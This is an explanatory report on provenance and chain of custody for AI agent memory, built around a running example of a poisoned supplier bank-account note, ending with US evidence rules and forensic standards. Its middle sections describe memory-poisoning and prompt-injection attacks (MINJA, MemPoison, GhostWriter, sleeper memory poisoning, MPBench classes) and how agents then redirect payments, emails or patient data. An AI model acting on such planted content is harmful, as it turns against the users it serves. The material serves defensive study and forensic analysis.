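# Chain of custody for what AI agents retrieve and remember

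## How agents retrieve and remember information

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by choosing actions, such as searching the web, reading a file or making a payment, and using each result to choose the next action. Many agents also save notes and read them again days or months later. Agents therefore act on text from users' requests, web pages, company documents, other programs and their own earlier notes. Often there is no dependable record of where a piece of that text came from or who could have altered it. Courts and forensic examiners have a similar problem with digital evidence, and they rely on a chain of custody, which is a documented account of who held an item, when, and what they did to it, from collection to use.

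Suppose a company's accounts department uses an agent. While looking up a supplier's delivery terms, the agent reads a web page that gives new bank details for that supplier. It saves a note, in its own words, that the supplier has changed banks and future payments should go to the new account. Three weeks later, an employee asks the agent to pay the supplier's latest invoice. The agent finds the note and prepares a transfer to the new account. The page may have been genuine, out of date or fraudulent, and how much anyone can find out later depends on what the software kept.

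### The context window

A language model answers from what it learned in training and from the text in its context window. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* defines the window as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself. This text includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, documents, the results of web searches and other tools, and the descriptions of the tools. Companies measure the window in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives one million tokens for the model Claude Fable 5.2 and equates 200,000 tokens to about 500 pages, so that model's full window holds about 2,500 pages.

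Accuracy and recall fall as the context window fills, and long tasks eventually reach its limit. Software usually handles this by compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary so that the agent can continue. In *Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems*, Infantado and Leroux (2026) argue that nobody should treat the window as the record of what an agent knew, because it is a temporary selection that software may cut, reorder or discard. The document is an individual proposal to the internet's main standards body, not a standard.

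The context window also holds little information about where its text came from. Software usually marks which blocks came from the user and which came from a tool, but nothing more specific. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, points out that a token in the window carries no source or authority tag unless somebody adds one by hand.

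### Finding text by similarity

A company's documents rarely fit in the window, so agents search a document store and copy the best matches in. This is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The search typically runs on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a piece of text, in such a way that texts with related meanings get lists that lie close together. The two newest models in OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* produce 1,536 and 3,072 numbers per text by default. The software computes an embedding for the query, compares it with the embeddings of the stored passages, and returns the passages that score highest on cosine similarity:

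similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are two embeddings pictured as arrows. The software computes a · b by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products, and |a| is the length of arrow a. The formula gives the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Microsoft notes that two documents that are far apart because of their size can still score as similar, since only the angle matters.

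In a simplified example with two numbers per text, the query about paying the supplier is (0.6, 0.8), the note about the new account is (0.8, 0.6), and a note about office catering is (1, 0). All three arrows have length 1, so dividing by their lengths changes nothing. The account note scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 and the catering note scores 0.60, so the account note comes back first. The calculation doesn't consider who wrote a text or whether it is true. An older, correct record of the supplier's bank details would probably score about the same as the new note.

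A plain similarity search also does not account for the age of information. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yadav in which standard RAG returned out-of-date facts 15 to 40 percent of the time when the underlying knowledge was changing.

### Long-term memory in four steps

Each session of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, begins with a fresh context window, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. To carry information over, an agent needs long-term memory, which is text or data that it stores outside the model and can retrieve in later sessions. According to AWS's *How it works*, the guide to Amazon's memory service for agents, document retrieval supplies current information from trusted sources, while memory supplies who the user is and what happened before. The supplier note fits neither description because it is a claim about the outside world, taken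 from an unvetted web page and kept in the store meant for personal history.

Most such systems follow four steps: write, consolidate, retrieve, act.

A background process can write memories, or the model can choose to write them itself. The AWS service first stores each message or tool call as an event, with a timestamp, a session identifier and the identity of the person or program involved. Nobody can change an event afterwards. A language model then extracts facts from the conversation. The default prompt for factual memories allows it to use only the user's messages, which would keep out the supplier's web page unless the user pasted or repeated its contents. In Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model decides what to write in text files that it can create, edit, rename and delete, so it could save the supplier note straight from the page.

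Consolidation rewrites observations or older memories into shorter stored memories, usually with a language model. For each new fact, AWS's default prompt gives the model three options: add a memory, merge the fact into an existing one, or skip it. A fact that contradicts an existing memory is added as a new one, so the store could hold both the supplier's old and new accounts. A merged memory keeps the original's timestamp, so a detail the agent learned in March can carry a January date. AWS tells the model to create a new record for facts that have their own dates, but this works only when the model identifies those facts.

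Retrieval brings memories back into the context window. AWS uses the similarity search described above, and Anthropic uses RAG to let paying customers search their past chats. Anthropic's memory files may not involve a search at all, because the software automatically adds an instruction to look at the memory directory before doing anything else. The text of the file then arrives marked as a result from the memory tool. In the supplier case, the same information had arrived three weeks earlier marked as a web page. Laundering is a transformation that makes content from an untrusted source appear to come from a trusted one. Here it happened without an attacker, just through saving and rereading the note.

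When the agent then acts, the question is how much authority a piece of content has, meaning what it is allowed to cause, such as a payment or a message. In the accounts department, the note could in effect redirect a transfer. Zep, a company that sells agent memory, opposes this in its *Memory security best practices*, which treats memory as evidence for a decision and never as permission to act. Zep tells developers to look up sensitive values in an authenticated system instead of copying them from memory, and to put the check in a gate, which is ordinary code outside the model that allows or refuses an action.

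### What a memory record keeps

Ding and colleagues set out what a well-governed memory would carry. Their record has eight fields:

- the value, meaning the remembered content
- the authority that permits it to influence an action
- the scope, meaning which users, tools and tasks may use it
- whether and how anyone may revise it
- its provenance
- a link to the decisions it influenced
- its type, for example evidence, preference or executable commitment
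- a timestamp

They find that most memory systems explicitly represent only the value. This slightly understates what the commercial services record, since they also store times and some form of scope, but it is close to right about provenance.

A memory in Microsoft's *Get a memory item* consists of an identifier, the time of the last update, the scope, the content and the kind of memory. If the supplier note were stored this way, an investigator could not even tell when the agent first saved it. The record in Google Cloud's *REST Resource* has a creation time, and the service keeps earlier revisions for 365 days by default, which would show whether the wording had changed. But metadata that might name a source is present only if the customer supplied it. In *Get Memory*, from the memory company Mem0, a record includes a session identifier, a flag for memories that the system synthesised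 instead of extracting directly, and a pointer to any memory that replaced this one. AWS's records have timestamps and a namespace, which is a path that by default identifies the person but not the conversation. None of the four has a field for an origin label, which the surrounding system would set to record the channel through which content arrived.

The omission is a design choice, and some products do record where a memory came from. Records in MemOS's *Get Memory* include the IDs of the conversation and individual messages that a memory is based on. Zep links each derived fact to the inputs that produced it. It also copies source labels from those inputs onto the fact if the developer attached them through the right function. Labels on ordinary chat messages do not carry over.

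So in a typical store, the supplier note would keep its gist, a date and the name of the account it belongs to. It would lose the page's address and exact wording, along with any sign that the claim came from a page and not from an employee. Some of this loss happens when the agent writes the note, and later summaries can add to it. Researchers have not focused much on this problem. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 deal with retrieving memories, 87 with validating them, and only 27 offer any way to roll back the effects of a bad memory. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared seven memory systems in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of how to trace an agent's evidence. They found that none fully supported either handling conflicts between memories or checking a memory against its evidence.

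### Prompt injection, and why a stored falsehood lasts

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions in text that a model will process, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker types into the chat, from indirect injection, where the instructions are in a web page or document that the model reads. December 2025 guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes the weakness to how models work. A model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far and has no inherent division between data and instructions. Engineers fixed a comparable flaw in databases, SQL injection, with queries that prevent a user's input from running as a command. The NCSC thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be fixed as completely.

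An agent that starts fresh each session limits the damage, because whatever misled it disappears when the session ends. Long-term memory removes that limit. Memory poisoning means getting false or hostile content stored so that it affects the agent later. Researchers usually measure it by attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, as each study defines it. Ding and colleagues explain that the effect lasts because the agent stores the content during one ordinary interaction, and the content can take effect after the attacker's session has ended. Filtering the current prompt does not remove what is already stored. On the day of the invoice, the employee's request is innocent and the web page may no longer exist.

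A false statement about a bank account would be enough to send the money to the wrong place, even if the page contained no instructions. A filter that looks for commands would not catch it. An honest mistake on the page would have the same effect as a deliberate lie.

### What an investigator would ask

If the supplier complains that the money never arrived, someone has to work backwards from the payment. Wang and colleagues list what a system should record for this purpose. When an agent writes a new memory, the system should record the type of source, the time, the agent, the supporting evidence and the transformation applied. At retrieval, it should record the query, the memories returned, their original sources and the actions they contributed to. The questions below apply this list to the accounts agent and treat reading the page as a separate step.

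| Step | What happened | What an investigator would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The agent opened the web page | What was the address, and when did the agent open it? Who could edit the page? Does an exact copy survive? |
| Write | The agent saved a note in its own words | Which session and model produced the note? Which words on the page does it rest on? Did anyone ask for it? |
| Consolidate | The system may have merged or reworded the note | What did the text look like before and after? Which other memories went into it? Who else could edit the store in those three weeks? |
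| Retrieve | The note came back when the invoice arrived | What was the query? Did the old bank details come back too, and how did they rank? |
| Act | The agent prepared the transfer | Did the account number come from the note? Did anything else support it? Who or what approved the payment? |

The last row obscures a distinction that Wang and colleagues insist on, between what influenced an action and what justified it. A false memory can cause a payment without justifying it. A log that shows the note in the context window just before the transfer is reason to suspect that the note influenced the transfer, but it doesn't establish whether anyone had good reason to rely on the note.

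### Provenance, custody, authenticity and integrity

Provenance is information about where content came from and how it was produced or changed. For the supplier note, it would include the web page that the account number came from, when that page was opened, and the fact that a language model reworded the content.

The chain of custody would also identify the program that fetched the page, the model that wrote the note, the store that held it, any process that merged it, and the search that retrieved it, and record what happened at each step and when. A note can have good provenance but a broken chain of custody, for instance if its source is clear but nobody knows who had access to the store during the three weeks before the note was retrieved.

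An item is authentic if it is what the party presenting it says it is. A file that the company presents as "the note our agent saved on 3 March" is authentic if it is that note, even if the account belongs to a thief. Courts have their own tests for accepting such a claim.

Integrity means that an item has not changed since a stated moment. A note may be unchanged since the agent saved it and still be wrong about the page it describes, because the model got a digit wrong while writing the note.

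The standard tool for checking integrity is a cryptographic hash function, which computes a short string of fixed length, called a hash, from a text or file of any length. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing one digit of the account number gives a completely different one. The function is designed to make finding a second text with the same hash impractical. Records in GoodMem's *Memory Model*, another memory product, can include a hash of the original content made with SHA-256, a widely used hash function whose output is usually written as 64 characters. An investigator can hash the surviving content again and compare the result with the stored hash. A match shows that the content is the same as when the system made the first hash, as long as nobody could have replaced both the content and the stored hash.

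Hashes are of limited use with agents because rewording a text changes its hash. If an agent writes a note about a web page in its own words, the note's hash will not match the page's. Connecting the two requires a record made when the agent wrote the note.

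## How false or hostile content gets into agent memory

A planted memory looks much like a genuine one unless there is a record of where each memory came from. Researchers have found several ways to plant memories, and some work on assistants the public already uses. The main success rates they report range from a few percent to nearly 100%, largely because they measure different things.

### What has to go right for the attacker

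Dash, Ge and colleagues point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) that memory poisoning needs just one successful write, whereas one-session prompt injection has to be repeated every time. Memory poisoning also differs from training-data poisoning, in which an attacker slips examples into the text a developer trains on and so changes the model for everyone who uses it. With memory poisoning, the model stays the same and the false content is stored as ordinary text, which the store's owner can delete once somebody finds it.

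An agent may write a memory because text it reads contains an instruction to do so, but Dash and colleagues describe three other routes. The agent may follow a general instruction in its system prompt to keep anything useful, compaction may save a summary when the context window fills or the session ends, or the agent may turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. By these routes, a false statement can enter memory without containing any instruction to save it, as in the supplier case.

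A poisoned memory does harm only if the agent stores it, a later search returns it and the model then acts on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured these stages separately. The chance that the whole attack works is:

P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if retrieved)

If each of the three stages succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack works only about half the time. Many headline figures cover only one of the three stages.

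### Early attacks

The first attacks of this kind targeted the document stores used in RAG. PoisonedRAG showed that a few documents, optimised for the purpose, could control a model's answers. AgentPoison, from 2024, extended the idea to agent memory and added a trigger, a phrase in a later request that causes the agent to retrieve the planted record. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, object that AgentPoison requires direct write access to the memory database, which someone who can only chat with the agent does not have.

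MINJA, a 2025 attack, needs only ordinary queries, but it targets agents whose users share one memory. Suppose hospital staff use such an agent to look up patient records. The attacker asks routine questions about one patient and adds a false remark that the patient's data is now stored under another patient's number. The agent answers and saves the exchange as an example for later. Over several queries, the attacker shortens the remark so that the stored examples keep the false link but look harmless. A doctor who then asks about the first patient gets the second patient's data. The original MINJA paper reported that over 95% of injections succeeded and that the attack worked over 70% of the time on most datasets, according to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), which retested the attack.

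### Getting the content stored

An attack that Pulipaka and colleagues call sleeper memory poisoning has one of the highest storage rates. A user asks an assistant to work on a document that contains planted text, and the assistant saves a false fact about the user, such as a preferred brand or an address where exported files should always be sent. The team paired 700 documents with false memories. To find a wording that worked across all of them, they used one language model to propose templates and another to criticise the failures.

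When models controlled their own memory tools, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false memories meant to change its conversation and 91.5% of those meant to change its actions as an agent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% and 6.5%. A cruder attack, which hid the same content in a fake user review, succeeded only 4.2% of the time on GPT-5.5's conversation cases. The 99.8% therefore comes from a tuned attack on the model where it worked best. It also depends on the surrounding software, because GPT-5.5's rate dropped when it received documents and memories presented in the style of Claude or Gemini.

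In a second set-up, a separate program decided what to remember. It saw the user's request and the assistant's reply, but not the document. The program still saved the false memory in 75.0% of GPT-5.5's conversation cases, because the assistant repeated the planted claim in its reply.

Attackers can also plant false content by email. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes the GhostWriter attack, in which the attacker sends a message or calendar invitation to someone whose assistant monitors the inbox. In one example, the attacker writes that a colleague's email address has changed. When the user later asks the assistant to write to that colleague, the assistant sends the message to the attacker. Across 16 scenarios, five memory systems and four models, the agents stored the planted content about 98% of the time, and about 60% of attacks later took effect.

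Dash and colleagues tested a wider range of methods in MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attack cases in six classes. They ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. The table gives their results as rounded percentages.

| Attack class | What the attacker plants | Stored, OpenClaw | Stored, Hermes | Acted on if stored, OpenClaw | Acted on if stored, Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
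| Explicit command | An instruction to remember something | 18 | 43 | 44 | 86 |
| Conditional command | An instruction that waits for the user to agree to something | 68 | 76 | 14 | 93 |
| Repetition | One claim many times over, so that compaction treats it as important | 45 | 85 | 11 | 70 |
| Plausible fact | A false statement with no instruction | 8 | 65 | 6 | 42 |
| False precedent | An invented record of a task that went well | 32 | 73 | 12 | 35 |
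| Poisoned procedure | A harmful step in a task that the agent saves as a reusable skill | – | 58 | – | 62 |

The study's headline success rate of 50.46% is the midpoint between the averages for OpenClaw (34.25%) and Hermes (66.67%), and it measures only whether content was stored. Multiplying the success rates of the two stages for each class, then averaging the results, puts the success rate of the whole attack at about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes. Hermes saves content more readily and automatically loads its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw retrieves a memory only if it searches for it.

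Some memory systems extract facts and reword them before saving, and this disrupts older attacks. MemPoison (Wang and colleagues) tested this on a personal assistant with 2,000 genuine memories. AgentPoison changed 72% of answers to requests containing its trigger when the store kept text word for word, but only 2% on Mem0, the commercial memory system described earlier. MINJA's success rate fell from 45% to 3%. The extraction step had discarded the trigger as noise, reworded it or stored it separately from the false claim.

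MemPoison gets around all three problems, so rewording protects a store only against attackers who haven't planned for it. The attack joins the trigger and the false claim in a sentence that makes sense only as a whole. It also makes the trigger look like a name, because language models tend to leave names unchanged when they reword a text. The attacker then adjusts the trigger until the embeddings of texts containing it are close together and far from those of ordinary text. On Mem0, the assistant stored the pair intact 98% of the time and followed the false claim in 95% of triggered requests. Without the joining sentence, the attack failed completely.

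### Getting it retrieved and used

Once an agent has stored a false memory, whether it retrieves that memory depends mostly on the subject of the next request. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, agents retrieved the memory for 90–98% of requests on a related subject and 3–18% of unrelated ones. When the memory was retrieved for a related agent task, the models followed it in 60–89% of cases. The paper's summary quotes the 60–89% range, which excludes unrelated requests and attacks that failed at an earlier stage.

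For GPT-5.4 on related agent tasks, multiplying the success rates of the three stages gives about 79%. But when the team ran the whole attack from start to finish, no model exceeded 66%, and the lowest rate was 3%. One likely reason is that the separate tests of retrieval and use relied mainly on memories the team had asked the models to save directly. These may read differently from memories that came from a poisoned document.

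Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tracked planted text over a longer period in *MemoryDojo*. They added the text once, to the result of a tool call in an agent's first task, and then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. With untuned text, the attack succeeded in 8–21% of later tasks, depending on which of five memory systems the agent used. Tuning the text for each memory system raised the range to 9–46%.

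Storage rates did not predict how often the poison came back in later tasks. The memory system Graphiti kept some form of the untuned text in 98% of runs, but the poison came back in only a third of later tasks because Graphiti's searches return facts about how things are related instead of the full stored text. In another system, A-MEM, it came back in 90%. Poison also spread in all five systems, because an agent that acted on a poisoned memory could save a new memory of what it had done, and a later search might return that one instead of the original.

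### When genuine memories compete

Many early tests used an empty or nearly empty memory, so a search had little to return besides the planted records. Sunil and colleagues repeated MINJA's patient swap with GPT-4o-mini and succeeded in 62% of attempts when the memory was empty. The rate fell to 6.67% after they added six genuine memories, two of them about the same patient. Their system ranks memories by how few characters separate them from the query, and the genuine records were closer because they contained only the right patient's number. However, the test covered one pair of patients, and 6.67% of the 50 attack prompts the paper describes is not a whole number. The rate would fit 15 or 30 attempts.

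In a larger test, Yang and colleagues loaded about 50 genuine conversations into memory before each run. The poison then affected between 0% and 5.32% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. Letta had no affected tasks, and it returned the poison in 7.94% of later tasks, compared with 55.66% without the conversations. Memora had the highest rate, 5.32%, but 45% of its runs included at least one affected task because a run contained about 22 tasks on average.

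Other tests found much less protection. MemPoison's retrieval rate stayed above 95% as the store grew from 1,000 to 7,000 genuine records. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an attack called PipePoison, which they tuned on their own copies of agent systems, in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*. With 3,000 genuine memories in the store, the attack still worked 59–69% of the time, even though the stores included the correct answers.

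These results are consistent if the subject of the genuine memories matters more than their number. Zang and colleagues also tried a search that gave less weight to older memories. After 100 further sessions, the attack's success rate fell to 49–59% when the new memories were on related subjects and to 57–66% when they were on unrelated ones. In the supplier case, an old note of the correct bank details would compete with the false one, but a thousand notes about catering would make little difference.

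### Why the rates do not compare

The attacks assume different kinds of access and knowledge, and their headline figures count different events.

| Attack | What the attacker must be able to do | What the attacker must know | Headline rate and what it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | Query an agent whose users share one memory | Which record to redirect | Over 70%: changed answers |
| Sleeper memory poisoning | Alter a document that the user gives the assistant | Roughly what the user will ask later | 99.8%: memories stored |
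| GhostWriter | Send an email or calendar invitation | What kind of request to target | About 60%: attacks that took effect |
| MPBench attacks | Alter a page, email or file that the agent reads | What the agent's public documentation describes | 50.46%: memories stored |
| MemPoison | Chat with an agent that has shared memory, or alter something it reads; then get the trigger into a later request | How a similar embedding model behaves | Up to 95%: changed answers to requests with the trigger |
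| MemoryDojo attacks, tuned | Alter one tool result | Which memory system the agent uses | 9–46%: later tasks affected |

Papers sometimes use the same term for different measurements. In MPBench, "attack success rate" is the share of memories that are stored, while in MemPoison it is the share of triggered answers that are changed. In MemoryDojo, it is the effect in the session where the agent first reads the planted text, before memory is involved. "Retrieval success" usually means that a search returned the poisoned memory, but in MPBench it means the agent's behaviour changed.

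Zang and colleagues put six earlier attacks through the same test, using GPT-5.4, 1,000 genuine memories and 12 combinations of agent and memory system. Sleeper memory poisoning got its content stored 40.6% of the time and GhostWriter 41.8%, far below the best rates in the original papers. The full attacks succeeded in 35.7% and 32.0% of cases respectively, against 73.4% for PipePoison, the researchers' own attack. The researchers had an interest in PipePoison doing better, and some of the gap may come from how they adapted the other attacks. Still, the drop shows that reported success rates depend heavily on the original test set-up.

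### Attempts outside the laboratory

The clearest evidence of real use comes from Microsoft (2026), whose security researchers reviewed 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts that tried to plant recommendations in assistants' memories. The prompts came from 31 real businesses, including a security vendor, in fields such as health, finance and legal services. The usual method is a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page, which opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Free software lets any website add such a button.

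The researchers counted attempts but did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the recommendation or whether anyone received different advice as a result. The article's opening example, in which a finance chief commits millions to a supplier because of a planted memory, is invented. Results varied between assistants and over time, and some previously reported behaviour no longer occurred in Microsoft's own Copilot.

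Dash and colleagues also list attacks on Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock among real-world incidents. Both were 2025 demonstrations by security researchers, Johann Rehberger for Gemini and Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 for Bedrock. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried their attack on live products. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. They chose attacks that had already worked in their own tests, so the results show that the products were vulnerable, but not how often an average attempt would succeed.

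### What a correct origin record would expose

Many of these attacks would have stood out if every memory had carried a correct origin label. In the basic form of sleeper memory poisoning, the memory describes the user's own preference, but the label would show that it came from an uploaded document. A label would also expose web page text written as if it came from the user. A false precedent would have no matching task in the agent's history. If the label also included the sender's address, an outsider's email about a colleague's new address would look suspicious.

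A label that names only the last channel would miss some of these attacks. When a separate program chooses what to remember, the false claim reaches it in the assistant's reply, so the label would be "assistant" and would omit the document the claim came from. The same problem arises when an agent writes memories after acting on poisoned content, or when a summary attributes to the user text that only imitates the user's messages. To expose these cases, the record has to trace content through every rewrite.

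Microsoft's buttons put text in the user's own input box after the user clicks, so the label "user" would be accurate. The software would have to record separately that a link supplied the words. MINJA's attacker is also a genuine user. A label with the account name would help an investigator later, but it would not raise suspicion at the time, because a shared memory is meant to hold other people's contributions. AgentPoison's attacker writes directly to the database and could also forge the label, unless a component the attacker cannot reach sets it.

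The hardest cases are those where the source is who it appears to be. Torres and colleagues include employees, contractors and vendors among GhostWriter's possible attackers, who can send false information from their real addresses. The new bank details in the accounts department's note could also have come from the supplier's genuine website after a break-in or a typing error. A perfect origin record would lead back to that website, but the account number would still be wrong. Stopping the payment would require a gate that checks the number against a separate source.

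## What courts require before they accept a digital record

A court could accept a saved copy of the supplier's web page as genuine and still find that the account number on it was wrong. Courts decide these questions separately. The judge first decides whether an item is admissible, meaning that the jury may consider it. The jury then decides its weight, meaning how far it should count for or against each side. In a trial without a jury, the judge decides both.

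The US Federal Rules of Evidence govern trials in federal courts, and many states have modelled their own rules on them. The federal rules already cover web pages, spreadsheets and copied hard drives, though their drafters did not have AI agents in mind.

### What Rule 901 requires

To authenticate an item under Rule 901(a), the party offering it must produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party claims. The judge need only decide that a reasonable jury could find the item genuine, even if the judge isn't convinced. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, contrasts this low standard with the usual test for admissibility, under which the party must persuade the judge that a fact is more likely true than not. Furman is a federal judge who chairs the committee that proposes changes to the rules.

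One witness is often enough. An employee could testify that she exported the supplier note from the agent's memory on a certain day and that the exhibit is that export. The proponent can also point to distinctive features of the item, or describe the process that produced it.

The proof a court requires depends largely on what the proponent claims the record shows. In *United States v. Vayner* (2014), prosecutors offered a printout from VK, a Russian social network, to connect the defendant with an email address that someone had used to send a forged birth certificate. The page carried his name and photograph. A federal appeals court overturned the conviction because nothing showed that the defendant had made the page. The printout was adequate evidence of what the site displayed, but prosecutors had presented it as the defendant's own profile. Similarly, showing that the agent opened a certain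 page is much easier than showing that the supplier wrote it.

Parties still fail this low standard when they offer no evidence that a record is authentic. In *Lorraine v. Markel* (2007), an insurance dispute over a yacht struck by lightning, both sides attached emails to their court papers without authenticating them, so the judge, Paul Grimm, refused to rule for either side.

### Authenticity, reliability, truth and weight

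An exhibit can pass one of these tests and fail another. The table applies them to the note that the accounts department's agent saved, with 3 March as the date.

| Question | Who decides | For the supplier note |
|---|---|---|
| Is it authentic? | The judge asks whether a jury could reasonably find that it is. The jury may still disagree. | Is this the note the agent saved on 3 March? |
| Is the method behind it reliable? | For expert evidence, the judge must find this more likely than not. | Does the software turn web pages into accurate notes? |
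| Is it true? | The jury, after hearing all the evidence. | Had the supplier changed banks? |
| How much weight should it have? | The jury. | How far does the note count against the supplier's denial? |

Whether a court admits an exhibit also depends on what it is offered to prove. The rule against hearsay generally stops a party from using a statement made outside court to prove that the statement is true. The company would face a hearsay objection if it offered the web page to prove that the supplier had changed banks. The objection would be weaker if the company offered the page only to show what text the agent had read before preparing the transfer. An investigation into a poisoned memory usually needs to prove what the agent read, since everyone may already agree that the account number was false.

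### Records that a machine produces

Under Rule 901(b)(9), the party offering a machine's output can authenticate it by describing the process or system and showing that it "produces an accurate result". The original committee note mentions X-rays and computers. The rule's wording is awkward because it brings accuracy into a rule about authenticity, and a genuine record can still be inaccurate, such as a ticket from a faulty scale that shows the wrong weight.

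Edward Imwinkelried, a law professor, wants Rule 901(b)(9) repealed for this reason. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the Texas Law Review, examines how much difference that would make. It identifies 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discussed authentication under the rule. The proponent had used the rule in only two of them. Thirteen also mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge, which could often authenticate the evidence instead. The sample is small and excludes exhibits that courts admitted without writing an opinion about them, so the rule may be more useful in practice than the count suggests.

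Some judges have confused authenticity with reliability in their opinions. A Mississippi court held that data on a UPS truck's movements was not self-authenticating because the accompanying certificates did not address the system's accuracy. In a case involving pictures of a roof, a Louisiana court relied on an earlier appeals ruling that the proponent of a Google Earth image would have to establish Google Earth's reliability, which is far more than showing that the image came from Google Earth.

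The same confusion could easily arise with agents. Suppose the company proves that its memory store always returns exactly what the agent wrote. The store's output is then accurate in one sense, but the model may have miscopied the account number from the page, or the page itself may have been wrong.

### Certificates and hashes

Since December 2017, a party offering a digital record has often been able to use a written certificate instead of calling a witness. For records generated by an electronic process or system, Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify that the process produces an accurate result. The party must notify the other side in advance and let it inspect the record and the certificate.

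The committee note gives two examples of what such a certificate leaves open. In the first, someone suing for defamation offers a printout of a web page, with a certificate describing how a qualified person retrieved it. Even if the certificate authenticates the page, the defendant can still argue that somebody else put the statement there. In the second, a certificate authenticates a spreadsheet but establishes only that the output came from the computer, so the other side can still object that the information in it is unreliable.

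Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file. According to the committee note, people ordinarily authenticate such copies by checking that the original and the copy have the same hash. The rule also allows other reliable methods of identification, so that it does not become outdated as technology changes.

A certificate under Rule 902(14) could show that the supplier note in the exhibit matches what was in the memory store when the investigator copied it. The hashes would still match if somebody had edited the note the day before. A certificate for the agent's own logs would cover earlier events, if a qualified person could explain how the software makes and keeps the logs.

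### When the chain of custody has gaps

A court has to rely on other evidence to establish who held an item before anyone computed its hash. It can admit the item despite a gap in the chain of custody if other proof is sufficient. In *United States v. Howard-Arias* (1982), one of the agents who had held marijuana seized at sea did not testify, and the defendant argued that this broke the chain. The appeals court accepted the evidence anyway. It treated chain of custody as a form of authentication and asked whether it was improbable that anyone had swapped the drugs or tampered with them.

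The US Supreme Court took a similar view in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009). It held that prosecutors could not rely on laboratory certificates about drugs without making the analysts available for questioning, but added in a footnote that prosecutors need not call everyone who handled the evidence. It quoted a 1988 appeals decision, *United States v. Lott*, for the principle that gaps in the chain normally affect the weight of evidence rather than its admissibility.

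Courts tend to be more demanding about items that look alike, such as white powder, than about items a witness can recognise, such as a pistol with a serial number. A stored memory is more like the powder, because anyone with write access can change a digit and no witness could spot the change just by reading the note. Judges also often presume that public officials took proper care of evidence in their custody. That presumption would be hard to extend to a memory store that a language model, a background process and several employees can all edit.

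### What forensic examiners add

Forensic standards are stricter than the courts, partly because an examiner cannot know in advance which gap the other side will attack. ISO/IEC 27037, an international standard from 2012, covers the identification, collection, acquisition and preservation of digital evidence. It does not decide what is admissible, which depends on each country's law. At a minimum, its custody record contains:

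- a unique identifier for the item
- who accessed it, when and where
- who took it out of storage and returned it, when, and for what purpose
- any unavoidable change to it, with the name of the person responsible and the justification

The last entry applies well to agent memory. The standard allows for the fact that collecting evidence sometimes alters it, for instance when a computer has to stay switched on, but requires someone to record and explain the change. Consolidation constantly alters memories, and the systems described earlier seldom record a justification.

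ISO/IEC 27037 also expects an independent person to be able to check the examiner's work. The examiner's steps should be repeatable, meaning that the same tools under the same conditions give the same result, or reproducible, meaning that different tools give that result too. Copying and hashing a file meets this requirement easily. Asking a language model to write the supplier note again may not, because the model can word the note differently each time, and its provider may have replaced it by then. An investigator therefore needs the model's original output and the input it received.

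The US standards agency NIST gives similar advice in its 2006 *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*. Examiners should log everyone who had custody of the evidence, what they did and when. They should store the original securely, work only on a copy, and verify the integrity of both. If they are unsure whether something needs preserving, they should preserve it by default. A typical agent does roughly the opposite, keeping its working summary and discarding the original.

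### England's presumption about computers

English criminal courts came to assume too much about computer records. Until 2000, a party relying on a computer record in a criminal case in England and Wales had to show that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed this requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, considered it impractical. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was in order unless there was evidence to the contrary. In effect, a defendant had to find some sign of a fault before the prosecution had to prove that there was none.

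That is hard for someone who cannot inspect the system. Horizon, the Post Office's branch accounting software, reported shortfalls that did not exist. More than 900 people who ran or worked in branches were convicted in cases that relied on its figures. The Post Office itself had prosecuted many of them. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had bugs that could cause such shortfalls, and that staff at its supplier, Fujitsu, could alter branch accounts remotely without the branch knowing. Parliament quashed most of the convictions in 2024. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how courts should treat computer records in criminal cases.

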